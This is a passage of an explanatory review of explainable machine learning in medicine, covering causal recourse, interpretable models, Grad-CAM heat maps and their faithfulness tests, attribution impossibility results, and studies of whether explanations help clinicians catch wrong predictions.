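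They acknowledge that people rarely know the true causal model, and a classifier can't supply it. BMI might raise glucose in one population, while a poor diet raises both in another. The two populations could produce identical records and therefore identical classifiers. A drug that reduces weight without changing the patient's diet would lower glucose only in the first population. Doctors need evidence from outside the model, such as a trial of the drug, to tell the populations apart.

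### Changing the condition as well as the score

Causal recourse would still recommend the drug that corrects the example patient's glucose reading, because it aims to change the prediction. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, therefore distinguish acceptance, a favourable decision by the model, from improvement, a change in the condition the model predicts. They imagine a hospital that admits visitors only if a model predicts that they are unlikely to have Covid. A visitor with a cough might get in by taking cough drops, but she would be just as infectious.

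Their method adds the condition itself to the causal model and looks for the cheapest action a that satisfies

P(Y = 1 after a, given x) ≥ γ

where Y = 1 means that the person really has the good outcome, such as being free of infection, and γ is the level of confidence she asks for. Only actions on causes of Y can qualify, so the method could recommend vaccination but never cough drops. For the example patient, it would reject the glucose drug.

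One could instead train the model to ignore symptoms, so that taking cough drops wouldn't lower its prediction. But König and colleagues point out that this may make the model less accurate, since symptoms are good evidence of infection even when treating them doesn't cure it. They also note that someone who wants to contest a decision needs an explanation of how the model made it, including its use of the cough, whereas someone who wants to improve her condition needs an explanation of what actually affects it.

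The experiments used synthetic and partly synthetic data, and the method's guarantees require correct causal knowledge. The method needs more causal knowledge than causal recourse does, because someone has to know what causes the illness as well as how the features affect each other.

Most methods still lack this safeguard, according to *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines what happens when many people follow recommendations that change only the score. If applicants open unnecessary credit card accounts to look more reliable, the accounts stop being evidence of reliability. The lender retrains its model, and the old advice no longer works. Similarly, if many hospital patients took the drug that corrects only the glucose reading, a normal reading would no longer indicate a low risk, and the model would become less accurate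 for everyone.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should build readable models for such decisions instead. If an explanation matched a model everywhere, she reasons, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it is right about 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which ones.

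This is a strong argument against relying on a surrogate such as LIME's, but a weaker one against Prospector's bars or a counterfactual, which consist of the model's own outputs.

Rudin also disputes that readable models are less accurate, at least for data with meaningful features. Her main example is COMPAS, the program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. It uses more than 130 factors, but a model with three short rules about age, sex and earlier offences was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. In her work on power grid failures in New York, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained more by interpreting the results and correcting the data than by switching algorithms.

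Rudin gives a tentative reason to expect this elsewhere. A limited data set usually allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and a large and varied collection probably includes some that people can read. This is plausible for patient records, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can find a readable model. She concedes that the search may require difficult computation and experts that many organisations don't have.

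Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes her proposal more strictly, as a ban unless the organisation can prove that no such model exists. That would be close to a total ban, since it is very hard to prove that nobody could build one. Rudin also suggests a milder rule, requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. This would have much of the benefit at less risk. She admits that a mandate applied too broadly could discourage companies from developing useful models.

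*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) replies to critics of black-box models that come with explanations. It accepts that the explanations only approximate the model, but argues that they can improve users' practical understanding, make doctors and AI more accurate together, and help doctors justify their decisions. *Data over dialogue* (2025) is closer to Rudin's position. It objects that an explanation adds uncertainty, because users also have to judge how faithful it is to the model. Testing the claim about accuracy requires a trial that gives doctors the same predictions with and without explanations. The studies of Prescience and Periop ORACLE didn't do this.

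### Readable models and causes

A readable model makes a pattern like the asthma rule easier to find, but it doesn't show what causes what. Rudin says a feature's importance in a purely predictive model needn't reflect a causal relationship. Caruana and colleagues make the same point about their curves, which could change shape if someone added a related feature and retrained the model. The predicted risk of death jumps at about age 67, and they can't tell whether this reflects retirement, a change of insurance, or chance. The logistic regression of the 1990s was readable, but someone who knew medicine still had to notice that it had the wrong sign for asthma.

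Some philosophers doubt that doctors need explanations. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, summarise Alex London's view that medicine often succeeds without understanding causes, by relying on associations that researchers have tested, and that demanding explanations may delay beneficial systems. But testing a model on past patients can't show that using it helps patients, whereas a randomised trial can show this for a drug even if nobody knows how the drug works. The asthma rule would have passed a test on past patients.

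Christian Herzog replies to London that trust also requires justification and accountability. Florian Boge and Axel Mosig argue that explanations in medicine should be tied to causal hypotheses that researchers can test. Mattioli and Pelillo suggest matching the explanation to the task. They think feature attributions may be enough to communicate a risk, but want a counterfactual or an account of the mechanism to justify an intervention. The counterfactual would have to come from a causal model.

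They also discuss a stricter standard from Federica Russo and Jon Williamson, who hold that a causal claim in medicine needs both a statistical relationship and a plausible mechanism. Only statistics support the idea that asthma protects against pneumonia, while the idea that early, intensive care protected the asthmatics also has a mechanism, though the project's doctors supplied it from experience. By this standard, the example patient's doctor would need to know how lower glucose could prevent the illness, and have evidence that fewer people who took the glucose drug became ill, before recommending it to her.

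## Heat maps on chest X-rays and whether an explanation matches the model

Doctors could object to the asthma rule because it concerned a feature they understood. The features of a chest X-ray classifier are pixels, and a single pixel means nothing to a radiologist. Developers therefore often explain a prediction with a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the score. A radiologist can quickly see whether the coloured area contains the disease, but she learns about the model from this only if the map matches what the model computes.

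### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) presented *Grad-CAM*, a method for convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through layers of filters that each respond to a particular pattern. A filter's output is an activation map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM uses the last layer of filters, which responds to complex patterns such as parts of objects but still preserves their position.

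To explain the score for one class, such as "fluid around the lungs", the program takes these steps:

1. It runs the network on the image and records the score y and the activation maps.
2. For every number in every activation map, it calculates the gradient, or how fast y rises with that number.
3. It averages the gradients within each activation map, which gives the map a single weight.
4. It multiplies each activation map by its weight, adds the maps together and replaces any negative totals with zero.
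5. It enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the image and colours it.

In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ and heat map = max(0, Σₖ αₖ · Aᵏ)

where Aᵏ is the k-th activation map, αₖ is its weight, and Z is the number of cells in the grid.

Suppose a network has only two activation maps of four cells each, with weights of 0.5 and −0.4.

| Part of the image | Map 1 | Map 2 | Weighted sum | Heat map |
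|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0 | 3 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Upper right | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lower left | 4 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Lower right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The heat map is brightest at the lower left. The pattern at the upper left counted against the class, but the heat map shows nothing there because step 4 removes negative totals. Averaging the gradients also loses information. If the four gradients for map 1 were 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6, the program would use their average, 0.5, everywhere, even at the lower left, where the gradient is higher.

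The grid is coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, it had 14 × 14 cells, so each cell covered 16 × 16 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide. For finer detail, they multiplied the heat map by the output of Guided Backpropagation, an older method that follows the gradient back to individual pixels and discards negative values on the way. They called the combination Guided Grad-CAM.

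Heat maps can help developers find faults. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. It did well on other pictures from the search engine but was right on only 82% of the test images. Grad-CAM heat maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of pictures the same, and retrained the network. It was then right on 90% of a more balanced test set, which is evidence that the heat maps had identified a real fault.

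### Heat maps compared with radiologists' outlines

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) tested Grad-CAM and six other heat map methods on CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays. The tests covered ten findings, including an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, lung lesions, and support devices such as tubes and pacemakers. The networks learned from labels that named the findings in each image but not their locations. For each combination of method and network type, the researchers combined 30 trained networks. They then turned each heat map into an outline by keeping only the pixels above a cutoff.

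Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. Three others outlined the same findings independently, to show how closely one expert matches another.

The researchers used two measures. The first, intersection over union, is the area that two outlines share divided by the total area they cover together. If each covers 100 squares and they share 50, the result is 50/150, or 0.33. The second, the hit rate, is the share of cases in which the hottest point of the map lies inside the reference outline. The radiologists also marked a single point for this comparison. The hit rate is more lenient; one heat map scored a hit with an intersection over union of only 0.078.

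Grad-CAM with the DenseNet121 network generally did best. The table compares this combination with the second group of radiologists, using figures from the July 2022 preprint.

| | Overlap | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average shortfall | 26.6% | 29.4% |
| 95% confidence interval | 18.1 to 35.0% | 15.0 to 43.2% |
| Shortfall for lung lesions | 76.2% | 65.9% |
| Findings on which Grad-CAM was significantly worse | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
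| Findings on which Grad-CAM was significantly better | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Grad-CAM had its largest advantage over the radiologists on consolidation, where lung tissue fills with fluid or other material. Grad-CAM's overlap with the reference was 56.1% better than theirs. Consolidation often has blurred edges, so the radiologists may have disagreed about where it ended.

According to the preprint, Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on findings that were small, complex in shape, or present in several places. The abstract of the final version, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, October 2022), lists only size and shape. Grad-CAM's coarse grid probably contributes to the poor results on small findings, since it can't accurately outline a lesion smaller than one cell.

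The radiologists in the comparison knew which findings were present and only had to locate them. To make the comparison fair, Saporta and colleagues based their main results on images where the network had also detected the finding. Those results therefore don't cover heat maps for false alarms, the errors a radiologist most needs to recognise. The maps tended to be more accurate when the network was more confident, so a badly placed map may be a reason to recheck the prediction.

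### A bad map or a bad model

Support devices show how hard these results are to interpret. The network detected them very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but the hottest point of the heat map fell on the device only 36% of the time. The network may rely on the device while Grad-CAM highlights the wrong place, which would make the explanation bad. Or the network may recognise these patients by something else in the image, and Grad-CAM would then be a good explanation of a model that relies on the wrong part of the image. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't distinguish the two.

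Some models base their predictions on the wrong evidence. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that diagnosed hip fractures mainly from the patient's characteristics and the hospital's procedures, almost regardless of what the X-ray showed. It also mentions a melanoma classifier that responded to surgeons' ink marks on the skin. A heat map that always highlighted the fracture or the mole would match a doctor's outline and hide the fault.

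Whether the fault lies in the network or the explanation method, the result is a warning for doctors. Pranav Rajpurkar, who led the chest X-ray study, says in Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* that heat maps aren't yet reliable enough to validate a model's individual clinical decisions. Some clinics already use them for quality assurance, according to the same article. But a developer repairing the system has to know which one to replace, the network or the explanation method.

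### Testing faithfulness

Radiologists' outlines, like the physicians' ratings of LIME's pneumonia explanations, show only whether an explanation agrees with medical opinion. They don't measure its faithfulness, which is the degree to which it matches what the model computes.

One test of faithfulness is to delete the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and see whether the score changes. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 photographs one at a time and recorded the change in the network's score. The rank correlation between these changes and the heat map was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. They conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful than the existing methods. That may be true, but a correlation of about 0.25 is weak.

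The deletion test has the same problem as Prospector's sliders. A photograph with a grey square in it is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the image looks strange. Remove and Retrain (ROAR) avoids this by training a new model without the features marked as important and measuring how much accuracy it loses. But the new model may not use the same features as the old one. In the patient example, a model retrained without BMI could use a "large waist" feature instead and lose no accuracy, even if the original model had relied entirely on BMI. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) adds that people who need an explanation often have no access to the model and so can't retrain it.

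In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed testing explanations by changing the model instead of the input. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so a faithful explanation should change when random numbers replace those weights. The researchers replaced the weights one layer at a time, starting nearest the output, and compared each new heat map with the original.

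Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed the same however much of the network the researchers randomized. Results were mixed for Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, and for a method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after several layers had been randomized, but the signs of the values had changed, so regions that had counted for the class could now count against it.

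In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. On handwritten digits, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the class. The researchers compare such maps with the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without a model or training data. Someone judging the maps by eye could easily believe that they explained the network.

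Guided Grad-CAM had the highest correlation in the deletion test but failed the randomisation test. This is probably because covering the main object in a photograph usually lowers the classifier's score, so a map that traces the object's edges matches the deletion results even if it does not depend on the network. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) also notes that methods that fail the randomisation tests can do very well on other measures.

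The randomisation test can also be unfair to a method, because the result depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that if a picture contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both produce a map of that object. The paper instead uses pictures with several objects, only one of which determines the label. On these, Guided Backpropagation passed the test. It highlighted the right object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for the random one.

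Pictures like these also allow a more direct test, because the researcher knows what a correct map should show. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME in a similar way on text classifiers that used at most ten words. But such tests rely on unusually simple models or artificial tasks, so a method that finds the one relevant object in a constructed picture may fail on a chest X-ray, where a network could combine many faint signs.

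### When methods disagree about the same prediction

Users who can't test faithfulness sometimes compare several explanations. Of the 25 data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees considered it a disagreement if the methods listed different top features, ranked them differently, or gave a feature opposite signs. They weren't concerned about different numbers, since LIME's weights and Shapley values measure different things.

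The researchers turned these answers into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. A stricter one, signed rank agreement, counts only features that also have the same rank and sign in both.

The researchers compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients, using large samples so that chance variation between runs of LIME wouldn't explain the differences. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Feature agreement, the share of top features that two methods have in common, looked better, but the researchers compared the top five of only seven features. Any two such sets share at least three features, and random sets would have an average agreement of 0.71.

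The methods disagreed more when explaining a network that sorted news articles by topic. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words had the same rank. For photographs, agreement depended on whether the features were patches of the image or individual pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of 0.001 on pixels.

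Two explanations can disagree and both be faithful if they answer different questions, as the example patient's Shapley values and the counterfactual that changes only her BMI do. But users seldom know which question they need answered. In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed people who work with these methods pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

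Agreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that their explanations match the model either, since two methods can share a flaw. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods agree about their predictions. Such models might be easier to explain, but agreement is weaker evidence that an explanation is right if the developer trained the model to make the methods agree.

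### What an attribution can't guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit on methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's prediction and the baseline prediction, as Shapley values do. It is linear if, in a model where features don't interact, each feature gets the attribution it would get in a model of its own.

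For example, three models might each predict risk from glucose alone for a patient with a level of 150. With one feature, the Shapley value is the patient's prediction minus the average prediction.

| | Risk at 140 | Risk at 150 | Risk at 160 | Average risk | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Model C | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.20 |

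Lowering the patient's glucose reduces her predicted risk under model A and increases it under model B, but her Shapley value is 0.20 in both. Models A and C behave identically near the patient, yet her Shapley values have opposite signs because the models differ for people with glucose levels far from hers.

The theorem generalises this example. Suppose a user sees only the attribution and has to decide whether the prediction rises or falls with a feature near the patient. Let specificity be the probability of recognising a rising model, and sensitivity the probability of recognising a falling one, each for the model where the user does worst. Then

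specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

No rule for reading the attribution can guarantee a better result than tossing a coin, which gets 0.5 for both. The same holds for deciding whether the model responds to the feature at all.

The proof needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the patient's value, and the baseline must include values outside that range. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof also works for features with more than a few separate values, but it doesn't cover the example patient's two yes/no features. Second, the possible models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the patient with a wide choice of behaviour elsewhere. This is true of neural networks of reasonable size but not of linear models.

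The theorem concerns the worst model in a large class, so attributions might still be informative for networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance. For a simple family of curves, the sign of the attribution was wrong for between a quarter and half of the models. They then trained networks on eight real data sets and tested how well attributions showed whether raising a feature would raise the prediction, and whether the prediction was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

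The image result is less relevant to heat maps than it seems. The researchers treated every pixel as a separate feature and changed one at a time, whereas a radiologist wants to know about a region. They also didn't test Grad-CAM.

Despite the theorem, attributions are reliable for linear models, and a gradient correctly shows whether the prediction responds to a sufficiently small change. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on altered inputs, as Prospector does to colour its bars.

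### Faithfulness in 2025 and 2026

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the 2018 randomisation test to an image classifier designed to show which patches of an image it uses. Randomising the classifier's weights changed the heat maps considerably, and the researchers take this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. But the test supports only the conclusion that the maps depend on the weights, because a method that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern would also pass.

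*The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by independent researchers (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), raises a different problem. If two features are closely related, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, retraining a model with a different random seed can reverse which one it relies on more. A ranking of the features must then change with the seed to be faithful to each model, because a ranking that stays the same must either be wrong about some of the models or treat the two features as tied.

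Caraker and colleagues report such instability in 68% of 77 public data sets. They checked their proofs by computer, which confirms that the conclusions follow from the assumptions but not that real models satisfy those assumptions. They also misdescribe a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues as showing that completeness and linearity can't coexist, although SHAP has both. Their central argument doesn't depend on this mistake, but it mainly concerns rankings for a whole data set, so the 68% figure may not apply to explanations for individual patients.

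Their remedy is to train at least 25 models and average the SHAP values. This makes the ranking more stable, but a hospital that used only one of those models would be giving its patients an explanation averaged over all of them. It could avoid the mismatch by averaging the models' predictions as well.

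## Whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong predictions

Even a heat map that matches the model exactly protects a patient from a wrong prediction only if the doctor can tell from it that the prediction is wrong and then overrules it. Testing this requires including some wrong predictions and comparing a group of clinicians who see the predictions alone with a group who see the same predictions with explanations. The studies of Prescience and AICare didn't make that comparison.

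### Clinicians with accurate and biased models

Sarah Jabbour, Michael Sjoding, Jenna Wiens and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of this kind in JAMA in 2023. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read vignettes (short case descriptions) of real patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette gave the patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians then judged how likely each of three conditions was to be a cause: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease. A patient could have more than one.

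According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, each clinician saw two vignettes without a model, then six with a model's predictions, and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. For three of the six, the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and for the other three, from one the researchers had deliberately trained to be biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heat map of the X-ray with each prediction and 231 to see the predictions alone.

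In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the university's own account of the study, Malcom and Smith describe a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older. The heat maps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant parts of the image, such as areas of low bone density, which is common at that age. Clinicians could therefore see the information they needed to reject the prediction.

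Without a model, the clinicians' diagnoses were correct 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change with each model in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Predictions alone | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model reduced clinicians' accuracy to about 62% without heat maps and about 64% with them. The estimated difference was 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so it may be due to chance. The researchers conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm. A useful benefit is still possible, since 7 points would be more than half of the accuracy lost. But even with heat maps, the clinicians clearly did worse than they had with no model.

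Suppose a hospital's model behaves like the accurate one for most patients and like the biased one for the rest. Without heat maps, the model would reduce clinicians' overall accuracy if it were biased for more than about 20% of patients, because the small gains on the others would no longer make up for the losses. With heat maps, the limit would be about 33%. That would be a real improvement, but it depends on two small differences that may both be due to chance. The hospital could gain much more by finding out which patients the model is biased for.

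The heat maps may have failed because they show which parts of the image influenced the model but not what it detected there. A clinician who sees colour over the ribs has to work out that the model may be responding to bone density, that low bone density is a sign of age, and that the patient's age doesn't show she has pneumonia. Malcom and Smith quote Jabbour as saying that the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it means. The students who looked at LIME's explanations of the husky classifier had a much easier task because they could see at once that snow isn't part of a wolf. They also judged one classifier from ten predictions, whereas the clinicians saw only three from a biased model.

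The study tested one kind of explanation on written cases, and another kind might work better. But a rule that depends on the patient's age is a crude fault, and clinicians would probably find a subtler one harder to notice. The US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make a model's logic transparent so that clinicians can review its reasoning. The results suggest that adding a heat map doesn't achieve this.

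### Why a trust questionnaire can't measure appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, so measuring it requires two figures, one for each situation. Suppose a model makes a yes/no diagnosis for 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. Three doctors use it as follows.

| | Follows it when right (of 80) | Follows it when wrong (of 20) | Doctor's correct diagnoses |
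|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 76 | 4 | 92 |
| Doctor B | 64 | 16 | 68 |
| Doctor C | 80 | 20 | 80 |

Doctors A and B both follow the model for 80 patients, so they might well report the same level of trust in it, but A is right about 24 more patients than B. Doctor C, who trusts the model completely, is right more often than B and less often than A. An explanation that moved B towards C would therefore raise both trust and accuracy, even though C never catches the model's mistakes.

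A questionnaire yields one general trust rating, so it can't show whether a person trusts the correct predictions. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), participants used a program's suggestions to make meals healthier and then rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. Those who reported more trust were more likely to follow the program's wrong suggestions about which ingredient to replace, but not significantly more likely to follow its correct ones.

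An explanation can also change how much confidence people report in a model without changing how closely they follow its predictions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. In their first experiment, people who saw a simple model's formula reported slightly more confidence in its predictions than people who saw a more complex model as a black box, but both groups' own estimates were equally far from the model's. The difference in confidence didn't reappear when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices.

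To measure appropriate reliance, researchers need cases with known answers, including enough that the model gets wrong. They also need a group of doctors who work without the model, because a doctor who agrees with a wrong prediction might have made the same mistake on her own.

### Studies of preference and trust in healthcare

Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) searched five databases in May 2024 and found 82 suitable user studies for *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*. They note that most papers on explanations measure understanding, trust and performance. They propose guidelines for choosing what to measure based on the system and its users, because researchers haven't agreed on a common framework.

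The review included only studies with a working model and excluded 19 healthcare papers in which people had simulated the AI. This is reasonable because real explanations have flaws that simulated ones may lack. But simulation lets researchers decide exactly when the AI is wrong, so it is a convenient way to test whether users catch errors. Buçinca and colleagues chose a simulated AI for this reason. The review may therefore miss some of the most direct evidence about overreliance.

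A survey from Bangladesh shows how little we can learn from clinicians' preferences. In *Bridging the Trust Gap*, Yesmin, Shirmin and Bristy (2026) trained a model to predict pregnant women's health risks and showed 14 clinicians three cases, one each of low, medium and high risk. For each case, the clinicians compared three displays. The first combined SHAP values with rules a doctor might use, such as one linking high blood pressure to high risk. The second had only the SHAP values, and the third had little more than the risk score.

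The clinicians preferred the combined display in 30 of 42 responses (71.4%). They said they would trust the explanation in practice in 54.8% of responses, answered "maybe" in 31.0%, and said no in 14.3%. Yesmin and colleagues conclude that the combination increases usefulness and trust. But the clinicians made no diagnoses in the survey and didn't have to identify wrong predictions, so the survey can't show whether the preferred display would lead to better decisions. All the clinicians also had less than five years' experience.

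Clinicians had reason to question this model. According to SHAP, its most important feature was a score for access to healthcare, which the researchers had generated from regional statistics and added to an existing data set. The score didn't measure any patient's own circumstances, and the researchers don't report whether the clinicians knew this. A useful follow-up would be to tell half of a larger group and see whether their trust fell.

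The display did prompt clinicians to notice that the model's inputs omitted the stage of pregnancy and any history of complications, both of which matter for the risk. This is a fault in the model as a whole, and a developer could correct it by collecting the missing data. The survey is better evidence for using explanations to find such faults than for using them with individual patients.

Trust ratings also depend on how the AI is used. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 166 laypeople to watch a technician perform an ultrasound scan for a blood clot. The technician worked alone, with an AI that monitored the scan automatically, or with one the technician chose to consult. Half the participants saw the technician make an error and correct it. Participants considered the technician more expert when the AI monitored automatically. In a combined analysis with an earlier study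 of academic advising, errors lowered trust in the human expert but had comparatively little effect on trust in the AI.

The AI in this experiment always gave correct help, so participants had no chance to learn when to doubt it. It also gave no explanations like those from LIME or SHAP. The study is still a reason for caution about surveys, because a hospital could change how competent its staff appear to patients just by changing how they consult the same AI.

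### Accuracy of people and models together

The anaesthesiologists who used Prescience may simply have followed a model that was better than they were. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found the same problem in studies of other tasks, such as predicting loan defaults. In every study, the AI alone did better than people with its help. Bansal and colleagues therefore looked for complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone.

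They recruited 1,626 people online and chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. In two of the tasks, participants decided whether reviews were positive or negative, with beer reviews in one and book reviews in the other. In the third, they answered questions from the LSAT, the law school admission test, and the explanations were short written arguments. The AI was right about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. People who judged reviews earned a bonus if they were right more than 90% of the time, which they couldn't achieve by always copying the AI.

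Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, which is the probability it assigned to that answer. Others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that LIME had identified as most important.

On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, which was better than either people or the AI alone. Also highlighting words as an explanation didn't significantly change their accuracy, which was 88%. The results for books and exam questions were similar.

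These averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and exam questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. The explanations made them more likely to agree in both cases, and so more like Doctor C. But when the AI was wrong about a book, people who saw explanations were about 5% more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were obvious to people, who then learned to rely on the AI less.

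Explanations may have added so little because the AI's confidence already pointed to most of its mistakes. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI was wrong about eight, and seven of those were among the 25 it was least confident about. A person could therefore do well just by taking more care when the confidence was low. This wouldn't work as well with a model like the biased ones in the hospital study, which may be just as confident about patients for whom its rule is wrong. Explanations could in principle help most in such cases, so it is more disappointing that the clinicians didn't benefit from them.

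The researchers also tried showing arguments for both answers when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. Replacing LIME's highlights with phrases that one of the researchers had chosen as convincing didn't help either. Those phrases weren't faithful to the model, since the researcher chose them without regard to what it used, but the result suggests that making explanations clearer and more persuasive isn't enough.

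Participants liked these explanations better, however. On the exam questions, 63% of those who saw written arguments that adapted to the AI's confidence rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence. The two groups were almost equally accurate, so Bansal and colleagues would have wrongly concluded that the arguments helped if they had asked only for opinions.

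### Noticing the model's mistakes

Experience only partly protects clinicians against wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to standard categories of cancer risk after seeing a category they believed a new AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The experiment didn't test explanations, but it shows the size of the effect that explanations would need to counteract.

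Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people catch more of a model's errors when they can see exactly how it works. They ran four experiments with 3,800 laypeople in total, using a model that predicted New York apartment prices with a linear formula. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The first three experiments also compared formulas with two and eight features. All versions gave the same predictions, so any difference had to come from the presentation.

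The two-feature formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. To test whether people would catch an error, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The bathrooms added $1,050,000 to its predicted price, although hardly anyone in a one-bedroom apartment needs three. A sensible user should have estimated a price much lower than the model's prediction.

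People who saw the formula corrected this error less than people who saw a black box, both in the first experiment and in the second, which used lower prices. They understood the formula, since those who saw the two-feature version were best at guessing what the model would predict. But the details may have distracted them from the apartment. They had also just worked out the model's inflated price themselves, which may have influenced their own estimate.

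The other two experiments help to separate these explanations. In the third, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and seeing the formula made no difference to how well they corrected the error. In the fourth, participants no longer had to guess the model's prediction, but those who saw the formula still corrected the error less. Warning some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms improved their estimates and removed the difference between the formula and the black box. So distraction was probably an important cause.

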